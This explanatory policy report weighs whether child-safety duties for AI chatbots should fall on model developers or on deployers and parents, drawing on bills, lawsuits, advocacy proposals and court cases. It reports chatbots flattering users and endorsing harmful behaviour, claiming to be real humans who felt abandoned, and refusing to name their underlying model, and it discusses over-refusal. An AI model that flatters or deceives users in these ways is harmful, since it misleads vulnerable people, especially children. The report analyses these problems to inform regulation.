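# Which layer of an AI chatbot system should carry safety obligations: developer design or deployer controls

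## What a chatbot system is made of, and who controls each part

An AI chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Its text comes from a model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of writing. The chatbot system consists of this model together with standing instructions, filters, memory, an interface and account settings. The organisation that trains the model is the developer, and the one that offers the chatbot to users is the deployer. Some companies are both.

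Chatbots sometimes give harmful answers, and lawmakers, companies and child-safety groups disagree about who should have to prevent them. Some want legal duties on the developer, who can choose the data, train the model and test it before release. Supporters call this approach safety by design. Others would regulate how people use the finished product and give parents better controls. A third view gives each party duties over whatever it controls. Most of the argument concerns children and teenagers. In *SB 1119* (2026), California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzes a bill on companion chatbots, which can sustain a social relationship with a user. The analysis cites figures from Minnesota's attorney general that roughly half of teens report using these chatbots and 11% do so daily. It also lists cases in which families or prosecutors link a chatbot to a young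 person's suicide or violence.

One word causes confusion. In OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance*, the rules that the maker of ChatGPT sets for businesses serving minors, "developers" are the businesses that build apps on OpenAI's models. Those businesses are deployers. (An API is the connection through which an app sends messages to a model on another company's computers and receives the replies.)

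### One message through a homework app

Suppose a 14-year-old is using a homework app whose maker rents its model from another company. She has a biology assignment on metabolism and asks how few calories a day a person can live on. This may be a homework question, but it may also be an early sign of an eating disorder. The answer she gets depends on decisions by several parties, some made long before she asked.

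The developer began with training data, mostly text from the internet. During training, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains, the network receives an incomplete sequence of tokens (small pieces of text), predicts the next one, and adjusts the strengths of its connections when it is wrong. The developer ends up with these strengths, called weights. They encode patterns and do not store the documents, so nobody can remove the pages of bad diet advice from the finished model. Instead, the developer has to retrain the model or train it further.

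Post-training came next. In this stage, the developer uses human feedback to make the model helpful and to teach it what to refuse. The committee traces sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with users, to this stage. It cites a 2026 study in *Science* in which AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than human respondents did. A model with this habit might praise the girl's self-discipline.

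The developer then tested the model before release. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls work on the general model "upstream" safety, and assessment of a system in the place where people use it "downstream" safety. Its example is a humanoid robot, which must limit its force around frail people in a care home. In a factory, the most important control may be a way to disable the robot before maintenance staff start work. Similarly, a calorie figure that suits a nutrition student may be wrong for a 14-year-old, and a developer testing a general model may not know that a homework app will use the model.

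The app maker has more control over the remaining parts. It writes the system prompt, which might tell the model that it is a tutor for secondary-school pupils. Editing this text is quick and cheap, but its effect depends on how well the model follows instructions. Khan Academy, an education non-profit, runs a tutor of this kind, Khanmigo, on OpenAI's models. AI for Education's *Real Talk About GenAI Applications in Education* records that early prompts had to include warnings, sometimes in capitals, that the fate of the world depended on not giving the pupil the answer.

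An input filter checks the girl's message before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the reply before she sees it. Khan Academy passes every interaction through a moderation service that scores it for hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content, and the service's customers can adjust the thresholds. A calorie question would fit only the self-harm category, if any, so that threshold may determine whether it is flagged.

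Account settings determined whether she could use the app. Khan Academy admits under-18s only through a school district, a parent's linked account or a teacher's essay assignment. A filter also checks chats, though Khan Academy says that "no automated system is perfect". If the filter flags a chat, an alert goes to an adult, but not always to a parent. According to Khan Academy's *What happens if my child or student's Khanmigo conversation gets flagged?*, when a pupil has access through school, the alert goes to the teacher, even if a parent has connected to the account. That parent can still find the flagged chat in the history.

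For an app on a rented model, control typically falls out as follows.

| Part | Who can inspect it | Who can change it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer | Developer | Before training; later changes need more training |
| Post-training | Developer | Developer; the deployer too, if the developer offers fine-tuning | Before release and with each new version |
| Pre-release tests | Developer; others see what it publishes | Developer | Before release |
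| System prompt | Deployer | Deployer | At any time |
| Input and output filters | Whoever built them; the deployer sees what they flag | The builder changes what they detect; the deployer sets thresholds | At any time |
| Model | Developer; the deployer sees only messages and replies | Developer | With each new version |
| Account settings | Deployer, parent or school | The deployer designs them; a parent or school sets them | At any time |
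| Parental alert | Deployer and recipient | Deployer | At any time; it goes out only after a flag |

### Where a measure acts and who owes the duty

The technical question of which layer a measure acts at is separate from the legal question of which organisation must ensure it is in place. Reading the table as a list of duties, with the developer responsible for the top rows and the deployer for the rest, would confuse the two.

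One company can build a filter that another runs. With *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI released written policies that define what a filter model should flag in teenagers' conversations, including harmful body ideals. Any app maker can download both the policies and the filter model, so a model developer built the filter and a deployer runs it. If the filter misses the calorie question, the fault could lie in the policy, the filter model or the way the app maker installed it. OpenAI describes the policies as a starting point and tells app makers to adapt them.

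A bill can also make deployers responsible for behavior that developers shape. The California bill, as amended in June 2026, would require the "operator", meaning whoever makes a companion chatbot available in the state, to prevent "excessively sycophantic" replies to children. According to the committee, sycophancy arises in post-training, which an operator using a rented model does not control. Such an operator would have to add instructions and filters, choose a different model, or press its supplier for a better one.

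*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of governance. Model-level governance covers the trained model, system governance covers what others build on it, and entity governance covers the organisations, including their incentives and decision-making. The paper, which comes from Google DeepMind, itself a developer, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that a system's provider is best placed to take at least some responsibility when its additions make the model significantly more capable. Its focus is on coding agents and cyberattacks. A homework app changes the audience but adds little capability, so the test would need adapting for child safety.

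How far the two questions come apart depends on the business arrangement, and three are common.

OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT, since it trains the models and runs the service. The service includes a teen mode, which OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says applies to users who give their age as 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. Parents can link an account, set quiet hours and switch off features such as image generation. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that trained reviewers assess a serious self-harm concern before any notification goes out, and that the parent receives a short description but never the transcript. Whether a law names the developer or the deployer, OpenAI owes the duty. If the law doesn't specify a layer, OpenAI can choose whether to address a problem such as dangerous diet advice through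 more training, stricter instructions for teenagers, a filter or an alert.

**The deployer rents a model.** Suppliers use their terms to shift responsibility towards the deployer. OpenAI makes its customers "solely responsible" for legal compliance and requires them to take reasonable steps to keep content suitable for minors, suggesting filters, monitoring and age assurance (any method of establishing or estimating a user's age). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tells organisations serving minors that they are "best situated" to understand how their users behave. It may also supply a child-safety system prompt, which it calls "not infallible". Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* bars under-18s from its own consumer service but allows other organisations to build products for them if they add safety features.

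The suppliers have a point, because the app maker knows that its users are 14 and the developer may not. But the app maker does not know what went into the training data or why the model answers as it does, and McDermid and colleagues stress that downstream safety work depends on being able to see the design. Goemans and colleagues suggest that detailed model cards, in which developers describe a model and its test results, could provide some of this information. The suppliers wrote the contract terms themselves, and those terms do not bind a legislature. Both suppliers also keep some control, since they reserve the right to audit customers and cut them off, and Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* adds that the company monitors use of its API for violations.

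Users may not know that one company's chatbot runs on another company's model. For *The secret ingredients powering AI chatbots*, Capelouto (2026) held dozens of conversations with companies' branded chatbots, and nearly all the chatbots refused to name the underlying model. Spokespeople later said that the travel site Kayak uses OpenAI's technology and the hotel chain Hilton uses Claude.

**When the deployer runs a downloadable model**, the weights sit on the deployer's own machines or cloud account, and the developer loses control of them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two such models, states that after release the company cannot add mitigations or revoke access, even if someone fine-tunes the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Deployers may also need extra safeguards to reproduce the protections that OpenAI builds around the models it serves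 itself. The document is called a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people will build the systems. Any duty on the developer of a downloadable model therefore has to be met before release.

Companies also change where they get their models. Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company, first trained its own. Futurism's *Billion Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI* reports that it increasingly relied on downloadable models such as DeepSeek and Meta's Llama. A duty that applied only to those who train models from scratch would have covered the company at first, then less and less, even though its product was still a companion chatbot.

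Parents appear in all three arrangements, and most proposals place no legal duty on them. The California bill would give them settings that only they can change, a notice within 12 hours if a linked child's account shows a substantial risk of harm, and a right to sue on the child's behalf. The protections still depend on parents. *ChatGPT for Teens*, a review by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates technology for families, points out that teenagers whose parents have not linked an account get ChatGPT's teen mode but no parental notifications. A linked teenager can also unlink at any time, in which case the parent is told but the alerts stop.

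### What a duty can demand

Saying that a company "has a duty" leaves open what it must do. The California bill contains four different demands.

The bill would impose a duty to test by requiring operators to carry out and document a risk assessment that covers the likelihood of harm, differences between age groups and data from actual use. An operator using another company's model can do much of this by sending test messages, but it cannot examine how the model was trained.

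A duty to achieve a result concerns what the chatbot does, whatever method the company uses. The bill would require measures that "prevent" a chatbot from encouraging a child to engage in specified harmful behaviours. An earlier California bill, AB 1064, which the governor vetoed, went further and would have prohibited offering minors a companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of such conduct. Almost any model is capable of an occasional bad answer, so a strict reading of AB 1064 would have kept most companion chatbots away from minors, however good their filters. Other provisions of the newer bill require only reasonable mitigation, which is closer to a duty of care, a duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm.

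A duty to provide tools is easier to meet and to check. The operator must offer and promote parental controls, such as time limits and control over the chatbot's memory. It can comply fully without changing the model, even if few parents turn the controls on.

Liability after harm influences companies through the threat of damages. Under the bill, children who suffer actual harm could sue violators for actual and punitive damages. Public prosecutors could separately seek up to $5,000 per child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Liability lets the company choose its precautions, but a family can sue only after someone is hurt and must show that the violation caused the injury.

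### Can later measures make up the difference?

Much of the disagreement over where to put these duties is about a factual question, which is whether measures added after training can reduce the residual risk from a given weakness in a model to the level a better model would have achieved. Residual risk is the harm that remains after every protection has acted. If later measures can do this, there is less reason to regulate training. Otherwise, duties on deployers and tools for parents will leave some risk that only the developer can reduce.

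Later measures compensate for a weak model if *p* × *m* is no greater than *q*, where *p* is the rate at which the weak model gives dangerous answers, *m* is the share of those answers that the measures miss, and *q* is the rate for a better model. In an invented example, the homework app's model answers dangerously in 20 of every 1,000 risky conversations, and a better model would do so in 5. A filter that stops 90% of dangerous answers would let 2 of the 20 through, fewer than the better model would give without a filter.

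But *m* may be higher than 10% for the dangerous answers the model actually produces. If 8 of the 20 dangerous answers are of a kind the filter does not recognise, and it stops 90% of the other 12, about 9 get through. Safety engineers use the term common mode failure when parts of a system that should back each other up fail in the same way at the same time. McDermid and colleagues expect it in AI systems, since two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations, and a safeguard made by fine-tuning the model it protects may inherit that model's flaws. A filter's average score on a standard test is a poor measure of this overlap.

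The comparison also depends on whether the better model has a filter too. With the same 90% filter, its 5 dangerous answers would fall to 0.5. A filter alone can therefore match better training alone and still leave more risk than the two together, which matters to a legislature that could require both. However, a filter that blocked every question about calories would stop every dangerous answer here and be useless for the biology assignment. Some weaknesses also hardly fit the formula, such as flattery, which can build up over weeks of conversation in which no single reply is bad enough to block.

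## The case for placing the duty on the developer

Supporters of a developer duty want the model itself to give fewer dangerous answers, so that filters and parents have less to catch. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), a proposal from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, starts from the premise that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children. According to MacKenzie, in *ARI Calls for AI Evaluations on Kids Safety at CAISI, NIST*, an earlier review by the group found that existing and proposed federal and state safeguards concentrate on age limits and parental controls, and that few address the design of the underlying models.

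### Reasons for choosing the developer

One argument for placing the duty on the developer is that some harmful behavior comes from ratings used in training, which a company that rents the model doesn't control. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general from US states and territories wrote to 13 AI companies about flattering and delusional replies. The state attorneys general (2025) blame reinforcement learning from human feedback, the part of post-training in which people's ratings of replies steer the model. People tend to like agreement, so the model learns to agree. Relying heavily on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks can make this worse. The attorneys general warn that such a model may validate users' doubts, fuel their anger or urge them to act on impulse.

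Developers may also have little reason to fix the problem on their own. In the *Science* study that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites, participants were less willing to repair a quarrel and more certain they were right after one conversation with a sycophantic model, but users trusted such models more and wanted to keep using them.

The case for placing the duty on the developer is weaker for simulated affection. The attorneys general describe chatbots that claimed, in conversations with children, to be real humans who felt abandoned. Training affects how readily a model takes on such a role, but a deployer can write a loving character into the system prompt. Americans for Responsible Innovation also traces many harms to memory of past conversations, which is usually part of the software around the model. Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary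 Report* (2026) finds little scientific support so far for a general causal link between design features and emotional harm, although a growing body of work finds a correlation between chatbot use and such harm.

A safety correction in a model's training can reach every app that uses the model. If 500 apps used it, for example, a rule for deployers would rely on 500 separate sets of filters, some of them run by firms with no safety staff. There are many failures to correct. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports that 32 models from nine providers failed, on average, nearly half of the scenarios in KORA, a benchmark of how safely models respond to children. Some providers did better than others, which suggests that developers' choices make a difference. However, the correction doesn't reach apps that stay on an older version of the model or copies that have already been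 downloaded, and a new flaw spreads as widely as a fix.

Developers also hold information that nobody else has. Belli (2026), a co-founder of Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, writes in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that even under the EU's AI Act and California's AI safety law, SB 53, the company mostly runs its own evaluation, picks the method, defines the harmful behaviour and publishes the result without outside confirmation. Researchers could study public posts on social media, but only the user and the platform see a chat. Common Sense Media's researchers get around this by posing as teenagers, which lets them expose a bad answer but not examine the training data behind it. Georgetown Law (2025) wants companies to audit that data for rewards for agreement or flattery, which only the developer could do.

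Having access to the data does not mean developers understand the model, though. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2026) observes that most computer scientists admit they do not understand how AI systems make decisions. This weakens the case for making developers guarantee how a model will behave, but has little effect on the case for making them test it and publish what they find.

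Some developers already do part of what supporters want, but they can stop. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that large AI companies have followed only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Belli gives two precedents from social media. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers in 2021, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a public research tool, in 2024. Commercial pressure can also work against safety. Leaked documents showed Meta training chatbots to message users first in order to "improve re-engagement and user retention". These examples favour binding rules over promises, but for deployers as much as for developers.

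Supporters also argue on moral grounds that families should not bear the burden of making chatbots safe. Nonnecke (2026), in *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*, compares chatbots with toys and cars, whose makers must meet safety standards before anyone gets hurt. Without a similar duty, parents would have to anticipate every new way a chatbot might manipulate their child. The Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026) draws the comparison with faulty airbags. Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI* (2025) says families spent years as the first line of defence on social media and urges governments not to repeat the mistake. Many parents are also poorly placed to help. Torney (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Common Sense Media, said that seven in ten teenagers report using AI chatbots, but only 37% of their parents know that their teenager uses AI.

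These comparisons explain why a company should carry the duty instead of a parent, but not which company should. A carmaker is responsible for the whole car, including an airbag it bought from a supplier. By that analogy, the deployer would be responsible for the finished chatbot.

### What supporters would require

Few supporters want a duty on developers alone. Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress for safety-by-design requirements and a duty of care that cover both developers and deployers. The duty would run from a chatbot's design through its operation. Companies would show reasonable care by evaluating their chatbots' safety for minors, and they would publish the results. Courts would serve as a backstop when harm occurred.

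The group argues that such a law could have led OpenAI to catch, before launch, the failures for which Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk". This is conjecture, and a company required to run an evaluation can still choose tests that its product will pass, so much depends on who writes the tests. MacKenzie describes the group's partial answer, which is to have two federal bodies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, develop national benchmarks for minors' safety. The center would then use them to evaluate the chatbots that minors use most.

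The Center for Humane Technology, a US non-profit, has proposed a framework that comes closer to a developer-only rule. According to the Transparency Coalition, it would place liability largely on AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

The state attorneys general made 16 demands, several of which concern how models are trained. Everyone who gives feedback on a model's replies would have to take training on sycophantic and delusional outputs. Companies would have to test models before offering them to the public, commit to publishing the results before each rollout, and let outside researchers evaluate systems before release and publish their findings without the company's approval. A company that found sycophantic outputs would have to disclose the specific changes it made to training data and fine-tuning. If it could not stem dangerous outputs, it would have to recall the product.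 The attorneys general also want companies to keep revenue out of decisions about model safety and to judge leaders partly on safety outcomes.

A deployer could meet other demands on the list, such as permanent on-screen warnings and age-appropriate conversations. The letter went to companion-app companies as well as to the largest developers. Pennsylvania Attorney General Dave Sunday, who helped lead the coalition, said in *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) that "producers, promoters, and distributors" must all ensure that products are safe before sale. The attorneys general asked for commitments by 16 January 2026. Their letter created no new duties. It relies on existing state laws on defective products, unfair practices and children's privacy, which they said the companies might be breaking.

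The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, proposes stricter rules in its model bill, the *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026). An evaluator assigned by the state would have to certify a chatbot before a company could release it. Evaluators would simulate minors in long conversations, and any substantive change to the model's weights would require a new evaluation. The operator would owe the duty of care to the child, and the developer would have to design the system and supply documentation and tools so that the operator could fulfil that duty. Both would be liable for injuries the chatbot caused, even if they had taken all reasonable care and no safer design existed.

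Common Sense Media concentrates on the finished product. Its founder, James Steyer, says in the Transparency Coalition's *New report finds AI companion chatbots ‘failing the most basic tests’* that companion chatbots are unsafe for children because their makers design them to create emotional attachment and dependency. The group sponsored AB 1064, the vetoed California bill. It and OpenAI then proposed a ballot measure on chatbots, but halted it after other child-safety groups objected to the text and to the decision to bypass the legislature. Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* also tests products against its own standards and publishes scorecards.

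### Keeping abuse material out of training

*Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) is the most detailed plan for safety by design, but it deals with a narrower harm. It sets out measures against the use of AI to produce child sexual abuse material or to help someone abuse a child. Two non-profits, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, wrote it with several AI companies. The phrase "safety by design" is older, and Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn credits the framework to Australia's online-safety regulator, eSafety, in Marketplace's *Rethinking the lifecycle of AI when it comes to deepfakes and kids*.

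| Stage | Main measures | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| Develop | Avoid data sources known to contain abuse material; detect, remove and report any that remains; keep depictions of children apart from adult sexual content; test the model for misuse and retrain it on the findings; mark generated images and video as AI-made | Mainly developers; also sites that host datasets |
| Deploy | Check prompts and outputs; let users report abuse; assess a model before hosting it; release it to small groups first; describe child-safety work in the model card | Developers and companies that host models |
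| Maintain | Remove models built to produce abuse material; reassess models already online; remove "nudifying" services from search results; keep protections up to date | Hosts, social platforms and search engines, along with developers |

Separating innocent pictures of children from adult sexual content in training data matters because models can combine concepts they learned separately. A model trained on both may be able to produce abusive images even if its data contained none. Thorn and All Tech Is Human direct this measure at developers of open models, because anyone can download these models and later controls are unavailable. They direct the checks on prompts and outputs at closed models, whose owners can still see what users type.

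They also allow hosting controls to substitute for retraining when a model fails its assessment and retraining is impractical. The host may then keep the model on its own servers, filter prompts and block downloads. The exception is a model built specifically to produce abuse material, which nobody should host.

According to Thorn, eleven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, have committed to the principles. The commitments are voluntary, and Meta (2024) promised to follow them "as appropriate". A year and a half later, Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) reported that leading companies had filtered multiple training datasets and blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content. The companies supplied these figures, and Thorn did not verify them. The report also found that general filters for adult content can miss abuse material, and that removing such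 material is not enough because the risk of recombination remains. More companies need a way to deal with that risk in text as well as in images.

Abuse material is an unusually easy case for this approach, since possessing it is generally illegal and no ordinary user needs a model that can produce it. But if a developer removed all writing about dieting, the homework app's biology tutor couldn't explain metabolism. For most harms to teenagers, the developer has to keep the relevant knowledge in the model and shape how the model uses it.

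### Objections of principle

**A developer cannot foresee every use.** The homework app's supplier may not know that the app exists. Supporters reply that a duty of care covers only reasonably foreseeable harm, and that use by children is easy to foresee, since 86% of those aged 9 to 17 use or interact with AI, according to a figure cited by Americans for Responsible Innovation. The lawsuit over the death of a teenager named Adam, quoted in The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies*, likewise claims a duty to "all foreseeable users" of OpenAI's GPT-4o, including minors.

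How much harm a developer can predict from tests is a factual question. It matters less under the Future of Life Institute bill, because a company could not defend itself by showing that its chatbot had acted unexpectedly. The bill reflects a value judgment that when nobody could have predicted an injury, the companies should bear the loss instead of the family.

**A single standard may make the model worse for adults.** *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, calls the duty of care vague. Companies afraid of lawsuits might make it harder for all users to get help with mental health, eating disorders or sexuality. ITIF also points out that people prefer sycophantic models and disagree about where politeness becomes flattery. Even Thorn and All Tech Is Human concede that cleaning training data too aggressively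 could reduce a model's other abilities.

The reply depends on the harm. Children and adults may both gain from a less flattering model, since the attorneys general list adults among the victims and the *Science* study found effects after a single conversation. A law can also define the term. The California bill, for example, would cover only validation that serves to increase engagement and is likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy, decisions or choices. Adults' and children's interests diverge more over sexual content or frank talk about drugs, which an adult may reasonably want but a 14-year-old should not get. A model that behaved differently for each group would ease the conflict, but it would need the user's age, which the deployer usually supplies. No experiment can settle whether adults should be free to choose a flattering chatbot that may be bad for them, although experiments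 can measure how much ability a safer model loses.

**Heavy duties may favour large firms.** American Innovators Network, a group opposing the California bill, says that it would impose disproportionate costs on startups. Nonnecke answers that a duty of care requires what is reasonable in the circumstances, so courts would be unlikely to hold a startup to the same standard as a large company, and that safety laws did not destroy the car and toy industries. But the size of those industries today is weak evidence of how small firms fared under the rules, and a flexible standard is hard to budget for. Large firms can also influence the rules. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to word state rules so that some of their key products are exempt.

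A developer duty could suit many startups better than a deployer duty. Most small firms that offer chatbots do not train models from scratch, and renting a safer model would leave them with fewer safety controls to build. The benefit depends on how broadly a law defines "developer". The Future of Life Institute bill includes anyone who substantially modifies the underlying model, which could cover a small company that fine-tunes one. Lawmakers can measure compliance costs, but they would still have to make a value judgment about how much competition to give up for a given gain in safety.

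Developer duties are harder to apply to open models. Thorn says that developers of these models should clean training data and document misuse tests just as they would for closed models, and they can do both before release. But once others have downloaded the weights, developers cannot carry out the recall that the attorneys general want. Liability for every later injury would therefore hold a developer responsible for changes it did not make and cannot reverse. Thorn calls for research into safeguards that survive such tampering, and if that research succeeds, much of this objection would no longer apply. Until then, a legislature has to weigh cheap models that people can run and adapt themselves against the ability to withdraw a dangerous one.

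## The case for regulating use and equipping parents

People who would put less of the burden on developers usually give one of two reasons. Some argue that safety depends on what people use a chatbot for, so the duty should fall on whoever puts the model to a particular use. Others argue that families want different things for their children, so the government should help parents choose rather than choose for them. Someone can hold either view without the other, and several groups that oppose rules on model design also oppose compulsory parental controls.

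### Safety depends on who is asking

Computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email itself may look like an ordinary work message about an urgent deadline, and the model never sees the malicious web page or attachment. A developer could therefore only stop a model from writing phishing emails by stopping it from writing emails. Disinformation raises the same problem. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading information did 50 times as much as false information to increase vaccine hesitancy, so a model that never wrote anything false could still supply material for disinformation.

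The difficulty can also arise when nobody is trying to harm anyone else. Suppose a nurse checking a patient's chart and a 15-year-old thinking about an overdose each ask a chatbot how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. If they type the same words and the model has no other information about them, it has no basis for treating them differently. A refusal would delay the nurse, while an answer could help the teenager hurt herself.

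The better reply depends on who is likely to be asking. Let *r* be the share of askers who are at risk, *H* the harm of answering one of them, and *C* the harm of refusing someone with an ordinary reason. Refusing does less harm overall when *r* × *H* is greater than (1 − *r*) × *C*. Suppose *H* is 1,000 times *C*. Refusing is then better if more than about 1 asker in 1,000 is at risk. An app that admits only hospital staff would probably fall below that share, and a companion app popular with lonely teenagers would probably be above it. A developer that trained in one fixed reply would give the wrong reply in one of the two apps, but each deployer could set the right rule for its own users with a system prompt or a filter.

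Narayanan and Kapoor stop short of proposing a deployer duty. They say that nobody yet understands well how to allocate liability for misuse. As a first step, they would require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Reviewing an account afterwards is easier than judging one message on the spot, because a reviewer can look at hundreds of queries together, but the review may come too late for the teenager. When a deployer rents its model, the developer often hosts it, so some of this duty would fall on the developer. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that developers should, morally, bear some of the costs of harmful uses, since they profit from the beneficial ones.

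Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* comes closer to a rule for deployers. The group, a US technology-policy non-profit, wants deployers to answer for the harm they cause to users of any age. It objects to the AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that would put most of the liability on developers. Under the bill, the developer of an AI system that caused harm would have to prove that it had adopted a reasonable alternative design or that none existed. A deployer would be liable only if it deliberately misused the system or substantially changed it in a way the developer had not authorised or anticipated. Public Knowledge expects that OpenAI could treat an occasional lawsuit as a nuisance, while many smaller developers would refuse to release open models because they cannot control what others do with them.

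Supporters of a developer duty can reply that the argument from context covers only some harms. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a direct response to the essay, accepts that some safety measures belong in the surrounding system but argues that others belong in the model, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor concede much of this. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they make an exception for AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whoever asks for it. They also say it makes sense to study models when the danger is that people will rely on flawed medical or legal advice. The app's information about the nurse's job does not help if the model gives her the wrong dose.

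Developers may also decide that some wrongful refusals are worth accepting. A model cannot tell whether the person in a requested nude image has consented, but many developers refuse all such requests, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a worthwhile tradeoff. In the formula above, *C* is small for nude images, large for emails, and in between for medicine doses.

The teenager also differs from a criminal, who can keep incriminating details out of the chat. She may have spent an hour telling the chatbot that she feels hopeless before she asks about painkillers. A well-trained model could connect the two. Rather than just giving a figure or refusing, it could ask why she wants to know or give her the number of a crisis line. Such a reply would delay the nurse by only a few seconds.

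A model receives much of its context, such as the user's age and earlier conversations, only if the deployer supplies it. If a teenager opens a new chat and says she is a nurse, only an app that checks staff logins can tell that she isn't. But the deployer of a general-purpose chatbot doesn't check staff logins, and may have little more information about the user than the model has. The need for context is therefore a good reason to put duties on specialised deployers, such as the maker of a hospital or homework app, but a weaker reason to exempt the model behind a general-purpose chatbot from safety obligations.

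### Families want different things

The case for parental choice is about who should decide what is safe. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that no single chatbot answer would satisfy every family when a child asks whether Santa Claus is real, who Jesus is or why a friend has two fathers. It makes the same point about calorie advice, and warns that a law banning the whole topic could prevent a chatbot from directing people to help.

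Cato therefore favours education and voluntary tools. It prefers bills like the AWARE Act, which would have federal agencies produce resources on safe AI use for parents and children. Besides ChatGPT's parental controls, it points to a setting that turns off one-to-one chats with Meta's AI characters and to screen-time limits on many devices. It expects companies to keep improving these tools because customers want them. Cato accepts laws aimed at specific harms, such as those against child sexual abuse material, but it opposes compulsory age checks. A company can only find out who is under 18 by checking everyone, and the records can leak. Discord, a chat service, suffered a breach of some 70,000 IDs it had collected to comply with a UK age-verification law.

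ITIF also starts with parents, but it would legislate more. It wants Congress to require operating systems to include a "child flag", a setting that marks a device's user as a child. A parent could switch it on once, when setting up a phone. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would then have to check for the flag and block that user, so chatbot companies would not need to collect anyone's ID.

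ITIF also wants legislation to give parents easy controls over time limits, flattering language and rewards. Colorado's HB 1263 prohibits points or rewards at unpredictable intervals that encourage people to keep using a chatbot. ITIF would rather require controls that let parents decide, because some rewards are good for children, such as a tutor celebrating an A on a test. It opposes bans on chatbots for minors, government-set time limits and legal restrictions on sycophancy.

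ITIF also supports some measures that go beyond parental choice. It favors rules that make chatbots refer suicidal children to crisis services, and it recommends Utah's HB 452 as a model for mental-health chatbots. Under HB 452, licensed therapists must take part in developing such a chatbot, and testing must ensure that it poses no greater risk than therapy with a human. These requirements govern how a company builds its product, but they apply only to a defined use.

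Parents can reduce a chatbot's flattery only if the model can change its behavior on instruction, which depends on post-training. It is also unclear which decisions parents should get to make. *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) describes a disagreement over how long a chatbot should remember a child's conversations. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wanted to let parents choose a longer period because memory could help with activities such as learning a language. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, replied that unlimited memory posed risks to children.

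### Filters, mandates and free speech

Advocates of parental tools in the United States also have a constitutional argument, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech based on its content. In 1998 Congress passed the Child Online Protection Act, which made it a crime for commercial websites to show minors harmful sexual material. Sites had a defence if they checked ages, for example by asking for a credit card. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2004) voted five to four to keep the law on hold while the case continued.

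The majority applied the rule that a government defending such a law must prove that the alternatives would be less effective. The law's challengers had proposed filtering software, which a family could install on its own computer. The U.S. Supreme Court said that filters restrict speech "at the receiving end", whereas the law restricted it for everyone "at the source". With filters, an adult without children could see legal material without giving a name or card number. The government had not shown that filters would work less well, so the challengers were likely to win. *Ashcroft v. ACLU II* (2004), a commentary in the *Cato Supreme Court Review*, argued that this burden of proof would matter later in the dispute, despite the deep split on the Court.

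By the same reasoning, a rule that banned content about extreme dieting from every model's replies would restrict adults as well as children, while a setting on one child's account would restrict only that child. In 2004, though, parents could buy a filter from a software company and use it on any website. Parents today can block a chatbot app altogether, but they usually cannot change its replies unless the company offers a setting. A government that wants parents to have the less restrictive option may have to make companies build it.

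In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld a Texas law that requires websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual content harmful to minors. It applied a more lenient test than in *Ashcroft* because, in the majority's view, the law burdened adults' speech only incidentally. Texas had to show that the law served an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary, but not that filters would work less well than age checks. The existence of filters is therefore no longer enough to defeat an age-check law for pornography sites.

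The Court did not overrule *Ashcroft*, and people disagree about how much else states may now do. Public Knowledge thinks *Paxton* probably allows age limits on chatbots designed for erotic conversations, but it opposes wider limits, which could keep children and adults from using chatbots to express themselves. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that legislatures have a strong constitutional basis for requiring accounts, age verification and parental controls on generative AI platforms in general.

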